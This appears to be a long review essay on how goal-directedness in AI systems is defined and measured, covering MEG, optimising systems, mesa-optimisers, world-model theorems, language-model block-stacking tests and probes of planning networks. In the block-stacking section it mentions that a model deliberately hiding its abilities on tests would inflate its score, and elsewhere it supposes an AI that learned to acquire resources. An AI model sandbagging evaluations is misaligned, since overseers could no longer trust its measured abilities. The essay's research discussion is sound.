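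They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right one, but a cliff runs along the top row between them. With probability 0.3, wind blows the agent one extra square up. The reward is 10 on the goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 anywhere else.

In the first experiment, the agent followed the best policy but made a random move some fraction of the time:

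| Share of moves made at random | Score for the true reward | Score for the best-fitting goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the moves become more random, as they should. The low score for the true reward when only 10% of moves are random is more surprising, because a faultless policy for the same reward scored 37.8. The score is probably low because, under MEG's model, a system that cares about the reward makes disastrous mistakes less often than harmless ones, whereas this agent is as likely to step off the cliff as to take a detour. The error model of Orseau and colleagues treats all mistakes alike, so it would fit this agent much better. A system can therefore score low because its mistakes don't fit MEG's model, even if it pursues the goal most of the time.

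In the second experiment, the agent always followed a best policy, but the researchers made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four along the top row and the last column:

| Length of the goal region | Score for the true reward | Score for the best-fitting goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward drops by about half, although the policy is optimal every time. When many policies do well on a goal, success is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it. The other score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so it appears to pursue only those. The best-fitting goal is then narrower than the reward the policy was optimal for, so the goal with the highest score may not be the one the designers gave the system.

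In the first row, the best goal the search found scored 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8, though it should score at least as high if the neural network can represent that reward. The search can stop at a goal that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that it gives only a lower bound on the highest possible score.

### What the observer chooses

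The choice of target variables probably matters most. If a goal can refer to the system's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what the policy does. For example, a clockwork mouse that always turns right scores 0.69 for the goal of turning right. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model against the text it produces would reveal little. They avoid the problem by leaving actions out of the targets, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative.

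An observer can also leave too much out of the target variables. Imagine a robot that goes to either the red room or the blue room, as instructed. If it is sent to each room equally often, it scores zero when the only target variable is the room it ends up in. Once the observer adds the instruction to the target variables, the robot gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the *evidence* that a set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goals.

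The results also depend on how finely the observer divides the variables. If the observer of a faultless mouse starts to distinguish going right slowly from going right quickly, there are three possible actions, so a uniform guess does worse than before. The mouse's score for cheese rises from 0.69 to 0.75 nats, although its behaviour has not changed. In CliffWorld, an observer who recorded only whether the agent was in the goal region could not have discovered that it favoured the nearest squares.

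Finally, the score depends on the situations the system encounters. The clockwork mouse scores zero for the goal of reaching cheese if the cheese is on each side equally often. If the cheese is on the right nine times in ten, the same mouse finds it nine times in ten and scores 0.37. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move takes one into a maze and the other into a room where its later moves make no difference.

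Two goals that predict an agent's behaviour equally well in one set of situations may make different predictions in another. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes that contained one object at a time. An agent trained on a red cross might want red things or crosses, and MEG would give both goals the same score in the training mazes. The researchers then offered each agent a choice between two objects, in 276 different pairings. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. When the researchers scored every object using some of an agent's choices, the scores correctly predicted which object it would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour did, which could not have been learned from the training mazes.

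Even an observer who knows the goal for certain may not be able to predict what a system will do in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments. The first gives a good outcome in 40% of patients and the second in 60%, so the system prescribes the second. It is then deployed on patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two models of the disease that agree on everything seen so far:

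| Model the AI system may have learned | Good outcomes with the first treatment, given the drug | Good outcomes with the second treatment, given the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 80% |
| Model B | 80% | 40% |

A system that learned model A will keep prescribing the second treatment, while one that learned model B will switch to the first. Both systems have the same MEG score before deployment. Roughly, the observer can rule out more of a system's possible choices if the new condition was already common among the observed cases.

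The observer's computing power also matters. To calculate MEG, the observer has to be able to test different policies in the system's environment, because a record of past behaviour isn't enough. MacDermott and colleagues ran only small experiments and expect large problems may be intractable. For the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues, the observer would again have to rely on a chess engine's evaluations, and a different engine might give a different score.

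*The Veto Variable* (2026) presents MEG as an answer to the worry that attributing goals is only a matter of interpretation, because MEG makes the interpretation explicit and relative to stated candidate goals. Two evaluators who report different scores for the same system can more easily trace their disagreement by comparing their target variables and test situations, but they can't use MEG to decide whose choices were better.

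### Prediction compared with experiment

In an appendix, MacDermott and colleagues compare MEG with the method of Kenton and colleagues. They mainly criticise the earlier paper for not settling which variables are mechanisms. A modeller can treat the location of the cheese as an ordinary variable that the mouse sees, or as part of the mechanism that determines whether the mouse gets cheese. The two models have essentially the same causal structure, but the older algorithm finds an agent only in the one with mechanisms. MEG gives the mouse the same score in both.

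The older algorithm looks for the utility among the variables in the graph, so in the mouse example it labels the cheese itself a utility. MEG instead adds utility to the model as a hypothesis about what the mouse wants. This is closer to Dennett's view that a reason is something that helps an observer predict behaviour.

Its main disadvantage is that it doesn't require anyone to change the system's circumstances, so the icy mouse that wants cheese and the clockwork mouse both score 0.69 for cheese. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that calculating MEG under interventions might solve this, but leave it to future work. A small calculation shows how it could work. Suppose the cheese is usually on the right in half the runs and usually on the left in the other half, and each mouse has learned which is which:

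| Mouse | Goes right when the cheese is usually on the right | Goes right when it is usually on the left | Score for cheese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless cheese-seeker | 100% | 0% | 0.69 |
| Clumsy cheese-seeker | 80% | 20% | 0.19 |
| Barely responsive mouse | 80% | 79% | 0.00005 |
| Clockwork mouse | 100% | 100% | 0 |

Kenton and colleagues' test separates only the clockwork mouse from the rest, while the combined method also tells the other three apart.

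The same change removes credit for lucky accidents. Suppose the rock in the pipe could have had any of ten sizes, only one of which blocks the water. If an observer treats its size as a decision, the rock gets the maximum score of ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats for stopping the flow. Over ten pipes of different widths, it fits only one, which is no better than a size chosen at random, so its score is zero. A thermostat likewise gets the maximum score in houses with heaters, but zero over an equal mix of houses with heaters and houses with coolers. The observer still has to choose the mix, and a thermostat tested mostly in houses with heaters would keep part of its score.

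### No cheese, a stone and a black hole

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard argue that MEG confuses pursuing a goal with being able to reach it. They give three variations on the mouse example.

In the first case, the grid contains no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good, so a mouse that wanders at random is indistinguishable from one trying to get cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive, because any agent would count as directed at anything it can't influence. This doesn't quite follow from the formula, which gives every mouse a score of zero because every policy has the same utility and the only model to consider is a uniform guess.

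They anticipate this reply in a footnote, noting that zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in this grid. All behaviours are therefore equally directed at the cheese, and the score doesn't show that the mouse lacks the goal. This is a good objection to interpreting the score on its own. A mouse that ignores cheese within its reach also scores zero, but there the observer could have seen evidence of the goal and didn't. Reporting the highest possible score for the goal alongside the actual score would distinguish the two cases, since the highest score is 0.69 for the mouse that ignores reachable cheese and zero for the mouse in this grid.

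The second variation replaces the mouse with a stone that craves cheese but can't move. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the theorem about influence may already cover this case, and it does if the stone's choices have no effect. If the stone has only one possible action, the upper bound is also zero, because ln 1 = 0.

A mouse asleep beside the cheese is a harder case for MEG than the stone. It could go left, go right or stay, and it always stays. It never gets the cheese, whereas a random mover would get it one time in three. The best-fitting model therefore avoids cheese and chooses at random between the two actions that miss it, which gives the sleeping mouse a score of ln 3 − ln 2 ≈ 0.41 nats. That is more than twice the score of the mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that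 consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability instead of a lack of goal-directed behaviour, and under MEG it can even look like a goal of failing.

In the third variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse falls into it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the theorem about influence "maybe" covers this case, depending on how one formalises it. Their doubt is reasonable, since the theorem applies only if no path in the causal graph connects the mouse's choice to the outcome, and a modeller might well draw such a path through the mouse's position. But the formula gives zero even then, because every policy leads to the same utility. The result changes only if the target variables include something the mouse can affect, such as how long it takes to fall in. A mouse that always took the longest route would then score above zero for the goal of delaying its fall.

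They also give an example in which two mice look for the same cheese and each must guess what the other will do, and argue that this kind of mutual influence makes the calculation intractable. An observer can avoid the circularity by treating the second mouse's policy as part of the first one's environment. The first mouse might even score well by walking away from the cheese, if the second mouse tends to follow the first. But the score would hold only until the second mouse learned not to follow.

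## Definitions that try to leave the observer out

Calculating a MEG score requires first choosing target variables and candidate goals. Other writers look for definitions that avoid this choice by referring only to how a system moves, how it works inside or how it stays in existence. If one succeeds, whether a mouse is after the cheese could be a fact about the mouse alone.

### Systems that settle on a target

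In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimising system by its physical dynamics, as one that tends to move toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed on the way. One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two by improving a guess step by step. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, it will still arrive at 1.414, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if disturbed in this way. Another example is a team of builders shut in with their materials and a blueprint. If somebody removes a wall at night, the builders put it back the next day.

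This definition doesn't mention an observer. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom whatever anyone thinks about it. Flint asks only about the system as a whole, so he avoids the problem Demski found in Yudkowsky's measure, which requires knowing which part of the world is the agent. The definition also excludes things that merely stay put. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but if a drop gets out, nothing brings it back. The rock that blocks the pipe fails for the same reason.

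Flint accepts that the ball in the valley counts as an optimising system, so the ball differs from an agent in degree. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can also get the ball past a barrier that would otherwise have stopped it. The system also becomes *retargetable*, because reversing one sign in the robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point instead, whereas no tiny change to the ball would make it roll somewhere else. Flint doesn't claim that every optimising system is an agent. A tree is an optimising system because it regrows after someone cuts it down, but no separate part of it does the optimising.

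Physics determines a system's target set only after an observer has chosen which variables make up a configuration. According to Flint, billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimising system, because moving one ball changes where they all stop. This is true if a configuration consists only of positions. If it also includes speeds, the configurations with every ball at rest are a tiny fraction of those possible, and the balls reach one of them however often someone disturbs them. Similarly, a falling stone knocked sideways still reaches the ground, but lands in a different spot.

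How "small" the target is also depends on how the observer measures it. Suppose a ball can start anywhere in a valley 100 metres wide and always stops within half a metre of the centre. Measured by distance, the target is 1/100 of the valley, or 6.6 bits. If the height of the sides increases with the square of the distance from the centre, the target measured by height is 1/10,000 of the range, or 13.3 bits. Flint doesn't calculate such numbers, but anyone who used them to grade optimising systems would have to choose a scale.

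A heated room with a thermostat is an optimising system, because it returns to 20 degrees after someone opens a window, and turning the dial changes its target. A trained network is harder to classify, because the answer depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. Flint says a feed-forward network, which passes information through once without loops, is not an optimising system if it just identifies faces in images. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues is also feed-forward. But if we include the board and a weaker opponent, the system moves from a great many positions to one in which the network has won, despite the opponent's efforts.

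### Optimisers that search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Whether it does so depends on the algorithm it is physically running, not on its behaviour. The person who designed a bottle cap was an optimiser, but the cap isn't, because it doesn't run such a search.

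Training a neural network is a search through possible weights, so the training process is an optimiser. If the trained network is also an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser. They distinguish its mesa-objective, which is the objective it uses, from its behavioural objective, which is whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from its actions. Arguably even a bottle cap has the behavioural objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

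Their example of an agent in a maze shows why this distinction is attractive. During training, the agent is rewarded for reaching doors, and all the doors are red. Its behaviour fits both seeking doors and seeking red things, so it may have learned either objective. If it is a mesa-optimiser, the network already represents its objective, even before anyone uses a blue door to test which one it learned.

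Stones and thermostats are not optimisers by this definition. A thermostat represents its target as a setting but doesn't search. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues is a less clear case. It picks the legal move with the highest score, which, taken literally, is a search through possible outputs using a scoring function inside the system. But image classifiers also pick the label with the highest score, and Hubinger and colleagues say they are not, in general, optimisers. Someone has to decide how much comparing of options counts as a search.

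They also assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, though they acknowledge that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one. In Sandmann and colleagues' puzzles, Leela's network finds the winning move but plays another, which suggests that search isn't sufficient.

The philosopher Leonard Dung instead distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control in *Understanding Artificial Agency*. A system with goal-directed control represents how valuable each outcome is separately from which actions lead to it, and combines the two to choose an action. A system with habitual control has learned only how valuable each action is. Psychologists test for this in animals by letting them eat their fill of a food. A mouse with goal-directed control will then stop running to that food, while a mouse with habitual control will keep running to it. The network of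 Ruoss and colleagues learned a score for each move directly, so it appears to have habitual control, unless it represents outcomes internally.

Dung also recognises a minimal kind of goal-directedness, which all living things have, and follows Dennett in treating it as an objective pattern in behaviour. Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, considers the intentional stance insufficient for understanding goal-directed AI and proposes six traits instead. The two chess networks have some of them:

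| Trait | What it involves | Chess networks |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understanding that it is part of the world and affects it | No sign of it |
| Planning | Considering many possible courses of action, including long ones | Leela's network looks a few moves ahead |
| Consequentialism | Choosing among plans by the value of their outcomes | Partly, since both estimate the chances of winning |
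| Scale | Caring about distant and long-term effects | Only to the end of the game |
| Coherence | Working as a whole toward the plan it judges best | Not in the puzzles of Sandmann and colleagues |
| Flexibility | Adapting its plans to new circumstances | Yes for new positions, no for new rules |

None of these traits refers to an observer. But two people who agreed on every row could still disagree about whether the networks are agents, because they might weight the traits differently.

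### What makes an inner state a goal

Definitions based on internal structure require that some state inside the system represent its goal. Searle would ask what makes that state a representation, rather than a physical state that somebody interprets as one.

Ward (2026) holds that a state that shapes what a system does, instead of describing the world, represents something only if its effect on the outcome is "decouplable" from behaviour. One reading is that the same state could bring about the same outcome through different behaviour. If the robot in the maze stores the location of the exit, it will make different turns from different entrances and still get out. If it stores a list of ten turns, it will get out from only one entrance. By this standard, the location represents a goal and the list doesn't.

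*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a 2026 workshop paper, proposes interventions to distinguish mechanisms that store and stabilise information about a goal from the mere appearance of having one. A thermostat shows how such a test could work. If someone turns the dial from 20 to 23 degrees, the room warms by three degrees and stays there despite draughts, so the dial stores the target. A stone has no such part, and someone who wants it to land elsewhere has to throw it differently. Flint's concept of retargetability is closely related.

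The test is harder to interpret for the chess network. If a programmer changes one instruction so that the program plays the move with the lowest score, it will play to lose. But that instruction contains no information about chess, so it would be odd to say the goal was stored there. The information about winning is in the network's 270 million parameters.

If the network reversed the sign of every score and the program played the move with the lowest one, this second program would make exactly the same moves as the original. One could describe it as trying to lose and always choosing wrongly, or as trying to win and writing its scores with the opposite sign. The second description is more natural, but the algorithm alone doesn't rule out the first. Inspecting the program's internals therefore doesn't completely rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational planner, because someone still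 has to decide which part is the goal and which is the planner.

A goal may also have no fixed place in the system. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports evidence that language models keep pursuing a goal by repeatedly working it out from the context, instead of carrying the same encoding forward. A researcher looking for one lasting internal state would miss such a goal. If the goal is stored anywhere, it is in the prompt, and the observer has to decide whether the prompt is part of the system. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* adds that researchers who look for goals inside networks, like those who study behaviour, assume they can list the possible goals in advance.

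### Systems that keep themselves going

A thermostat can fail to keep a room at 20 degrees, but this is a failure only by the standards of whoever set the dial. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, look for systems with standards of their own. They set three conditions for agency:

- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
- Asymmetry: it is a source of activity, and doesn't just react to what happens around it.
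- Normativity: it regulates this activity according to norms.

The norms come from the system's need to keep itself going. A bacterium that swims away from food starves, so it can go wrong whether or not anyone is watching. A candle flame also sustains itself, by melting its own wax, but it doesn't change what it does when the wax runs low. Barandiaran and colleagues think even very simple protocells can be agents.

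This answers the problem of the ball in the valley more clearly, because once the ball reaches the bottom, it needs to do nothing more to stay there. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) attributes agency to systems that remain far from equilibrium, in which goals take the place of equilibria. *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (Barandiaran and Rama) describes goals as temporary attractors, which resemble Flint's target sets. It derives the norms from how the organism maintains itself now, whereas most philosophers in the field derive them from what evolution selected the organism's parts to do.

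By this definition, most AI systems have no goals of their own. The chess network's weights remain on the disk whether it wins or loses, and an ordinary language model's weights also remain however well it performs. The three conditions don't require an agent to be alive, as Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, so a program that had to earn the rent for its server and changed how it worked when money ran short might meet them.

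A system that isn't an agent in this sense can still be dangerous. The chess network beats strong players even though nothing is at stake for it, and an AI system that had learned to acquire resources could also cause harm with nothing at stake for it. The definition is more useful for judging whether success matters to the system than for predicting what the system will do.

The observer still has to decide what counts as the system. If it is the program on that server, paying the rent keeps it running. If it is the weights, and there are copies elsewhere, the system survives even if the rent goes unpaid. Abel and colleagues argue that all three conditions depend on choices of this kind.

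In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) looks for the boundary in a system's causal structure. She compares two types of small neural network that evolved to control simulated organisms in the same environment. One type is feed-forward, while the other contains elements that affect one another. Both types are equally fit, but only the second forms a causally autonomous whole. Albantakis concludes that finding out whether goals mean anything to a system requires understanding what it is rather than what it does. The feed-forward chess network would presumably fail this test of causal autonomy however well it played.

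### From competent behaviour to a world model

Observers can often see only a system's behaviour, so it would help if behaviour revealed internal structure. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* lists several conjectures of this kind, including one that an agent which tends to achieve its goal will contain explicit optimisation. Researchers have proved the weaker claim that sufficiently capable agents must have learned a model of their world. "World model" has many meanings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out, but in these theorems it means the probabilities or causal relations that govern the environment.

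In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider agents that adapt when their environment changes. Suppose someone bets at even odds on whether it will rain, and an experimenter makes it rain with an announced probability, otherwise leaving the weather alone. If the bettor always bets optimally and switches from "dry" to "rain" when this probability passes 0.375, the natural chance of rain must be 0.2, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments, enough of these switching points reveal every causal relation that leads to the agent's utility. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, the switching points reveal an approximate model.

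The proof makes strong assumptions. The agent must do well after every local change to any variable in the environment, and after any random mixture of such changes. It must also know which change occurred, and the observer must know the agent's utility function. The agent's decision must not affect the parts of the environment that its utility depends on. This last assumption allows forecasting but excludes the mouse on ice, whose choice affects where it ends up. Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop it.

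*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. Given a goal made up of at most *n* steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

The icy mouse can illustrate the proof if it is able to return to the middle square and follow instructions. We ask it to try going right 20 times. Before it starts, it must choose between two goals: to end up on the right at most *r* times, or more than *r* times. It really does end up on the right 75% of the time, so its chances are:

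| *r* | Chance of at most *r* | Chance of more than *r* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.21 | 0.79 | More than *r* |
| 14 | 0.38 | 0.62 | More than *r* |
| 15 | 0.59 | 0.41 | At most *r* |
| 16 | 0.77 | 0.23 | At most *r* |

A mouse that always chooses correctly switches at 15, from which the observer can work out that the probability is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75. If δ is 0.5, the mouse may choose wrongly at 14 or 15 but not at 13 or 16, so the observer can still place the probability between about 0.70 and 0.80. In general, if the true probability is *P*, the error is at most

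√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

When *P* is 0.75 and δ is 0.2, this is about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to the stone, the thermostat or the chess network, because none of them can pursue a wide range of goals with many steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent doesn't need a world model if its goals depend only on the immediate result of its next action. It can choose the best action without representing how likely that action is to succeed.

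Even for agents that meet the assumptions, "contain" has a weak meaning, because the observer recovers the model entirely from the agent's choices. An enormous table like Block's, listing the right action for every goal and history, would therefore contain a world model too. Richens and colleagues say they haven't shown that an agent uses the model to plan. The theorem also gives no reason to think the agent is an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

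*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, as long as δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two goals would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. The paper also extends the theorem to agents that can't fully observe their environment, even if every state looks the same to them, because the goals in the proof have no time limit. After its first choice, the agent can wander at random until it reaches the right state, so it only needs to work out which goal is more likely to succeed.

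This extension requires goals stated in terms of the environment's real states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent that observes the same thing in every state can be optimal without knowing anything about how its world works. Someone therefore has to choose the variables for stating the goals before applying the theorem.

The theorem also takes the goals as given. Richens and colleagues use them to find a world model, the reverse of inverse reinforcement learning, so an observer who doesn't know a system's goals can't use their result to find them.

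## Measuring goal-directedness in neural networks

Researchers have looked for goal-directedness in the behaviour, activations and weights of trained networks. Most choose a goal first, as Richens and colleagues do, and then ask how fully the network pursues it or where the network stores the information needed to reach it.

### Willingness and ability

Imagine two mice that each go toward the cheese 80% of the time. One has a poor sense of smell and does its best. The other could find the cheese every time but often doesn't bother. Both have the same MEG score, 0.19 nats. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, want a measure that tells them apart. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use the abilities and resources it has to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

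(actual performance − random performance) ÷ (performance with full use of its abilities − random performance).

If the cheese is always on one of two sides, a random mouse finds it half the time, and the scores are:

| Mouse | Finds the cheese | Would find it with full use of its abilities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor nose, does its best | 80% | 80% | 1 |
| Perfect nose, often doesn't bother | 80% | 100% | 0.6 |
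| Perfect nose, chooses at random | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| Perfect nose, avoids cheese | 0% | 100% | −1 |

Unlike MEG, this formula distinguishes avoiding the cheese from seeking it. A score above 1 would mean that the observer had underestimated the mouse.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* suggests that adjusting for ability could deal with some of its own counterexamples to MEG, such as the stone that craves cheese and the mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it goes. Neither can do better or worse than chance, so the adjusted formula divides zero by zero and gives no score. That seems more accurate than MEG's score of zero, because nothing the stone or the mouse did could have been evidence for or against the goal.

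Not everyone separates the two qualities. *Defining AI Agents* describes goal-directed behaviour as an *ability* to form, understand and achieve objectives. By that definition, a poor nose makes a mouse less goal-directed. Two evaluators could therefore disagree about the first mouse in the table only because they define goal-directedness differently.

### Language models that stack blocks

To use the formula, an observer has to know what a system could do if it tried. Everitt and colleagues therefore chose tasks they could split into parts and tested language models on each part separately. The tasks took place in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. The models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. With one reading each, an 8 cm block looks taller than a 9 cm one about one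 time in five, but with ten readings each, this happens less than once in a hundred.

There were four main tasks:

- Information gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks of unknown height.
- Cognitive effort: divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as nearly equal as possible, and just state the answer.
- Plan and execute: build those two towers, in an environment that randomly changes 20% of the model's actions and sometimes interrupts with a passage from Wikipedia.
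- Combined: do the same without knowing the heights.

For the information-gathering task, they estimated what full use of a model's abilities would achieve in three steps:

1. Ask the model only to estimate the height of a single block, many times over, and record its errors.
2. Take the blocks from a real run, add one of these errors to each true height, and pick the two blocks that now seem tallest.
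3. Repeat this 10,000 times and average the true heights of the resulting towers.

The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and used three, four and five blocks. Most models didn't use their abilities fully. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but even they seemed to fall a little short when they had to measure the blocks. Every model took fewer readings per block when it needed the heights for a larger task than when estimating a height was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then built poor towers without taking them.

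The scores differed from success rates, as the formula was designed to allow. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers, but no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, so they scored lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made about as many mistakes on this combined task as expected from the separate tests, so they scored very high.

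The length of the conversation can't fully explain why the models fall short on the whole task. When the researchers led the Gemini models through the parts one at a time within a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they faced the whole task at once. Encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it stayed well below what its abilities allowed.

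All this assumes that models try hard on the separate tests. If the lazy mouse with the perfect nose is just as lazy when someone tests its nose, the observer will think it can find the cheese only 80% of the time, and its score will rise from 0.6 to 1. A model that deliberately hid its abilities would raise its score in the same way. In one of the height tests, Gemini 1.5 Flash took three readings and submitted their average, though it could have taken thirty. Everitt and colleagues expect small tasks to need less motivation than large ones. The drop in readings supports them, but it shows only that the models try less hard on large tasks, not how hard they try on small ones.

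The experimenter also chooses the goal, the way to split the task, and random action as the baseline. Some models used their abilities fully on the cognitive-effort task but not on others, so a high score on one task doesn't rule out a low score on another. A low score also doesn't mean that a model lacks goals, because its training may have rewarded short answers or quick completion, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing those instead.

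These results describe models that are now well out of date. The researchers also tried "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, but these often made up the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult. Nobody seems to have published a replication on newer models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), those models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. A system that can do this probably doesn't give up as easily as the models of early 2025, but nobody can work out its score from this alone, because the score depends on what else it could have done.

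### Comparing a model's moves with its map

A system can also fail because it is wrong about its surroundings. A mouse that runs left because it believes the cheese is on the left may be as determined as one that runs right and finds it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to account for this by reading a model's beliefs from its activations. The model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, had to move to a goal square on grids between 7 and 15 squares wide, ranging from no obstacles to a full maze. The prompt showed the whole grid as text.

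The researchers first looked only at the model's behaviour. On the smallest grids, 97% of its moves were the best available, compared with 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves took it toward the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who considered only the goal square as a possible goal would have attributed these moves to carelessness.

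The researchers then trained probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid. For each square, a probe used the model's activations to predict whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. A nonlinear probe got about 70% of squares right and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their actual positions. A linear probe did much worse, getting 39% of squares right on grids where the nonlinear probe got 76%.

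The model's moves can also be judged against the decoded maps. On average, 87% of moves were best on the real grid and 82.5% were best on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 58% were correct on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that an imprecise representation of the grid explains a substantial share of the mistakes, and that those mistakes needn't count against the model's goal-directedness.

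It isn't clear how impressive 58% is. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so about half of all moves would count as correct even on a map that showed the goal in a random place. Overall, the real grid also predicts the model's moves better than the decoded map does. The researchers think this may be because they reduced each blurred map to a single most likely position for the agent and the goal. When they allowed several candidate positions, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid, but some of that improvement comes automatically from counting more moves as correct.

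A probe could also decode some of the model's plans. It correctly predicted the next move 42% of the time before the model reasoned about the grid and 66% of the time afterward. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the next five moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Reasoning seems to make the next move easier to decode but the longer plan harder.

A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. To test for this, the researchers replaced some activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in one layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model's answer.

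Even a perfect map would show only that the model represents the location of the goal square, which a model instructed to avoid that square would also need to do. The researchers wrote the goal into the prompt and decided what a square could contain, and their probes could detect only what they were trained to detect.

### Changing a plan inside a network

The evidence that a network acts on its plans is much better for Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid and one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. They guessed that its plans consisted of two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step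 onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Linear probes predicted both facts far more accurately from the network's activations for that square than similar probes did from the board. The decoded plans also improved when the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move.

The researchers then tried to change the network's plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short route or a long one, and another 200 in which a box could take either. The network normally solves these levels by the short route. The researchers used the directions their probes had learned to alter its activations so that it would represent the long route instead. They counted an attempt as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of a similar size with random probes.

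| Layer altered | Player takes the long route | Same, with random probes | Box takes the long route | Same, with random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Changing the decoded plan usually changes what the network does, so the plan isn't just a by-product of the network's decisions. The experiment also helps separate the plan from the goal. In each successful attempt, the network took a worse route but still put every box on a target, so whatever makes it solve puzzles survived the change. But an observer who described its goal as solving the puzzle *by the shortest route* would have to say that the goal had changed too.

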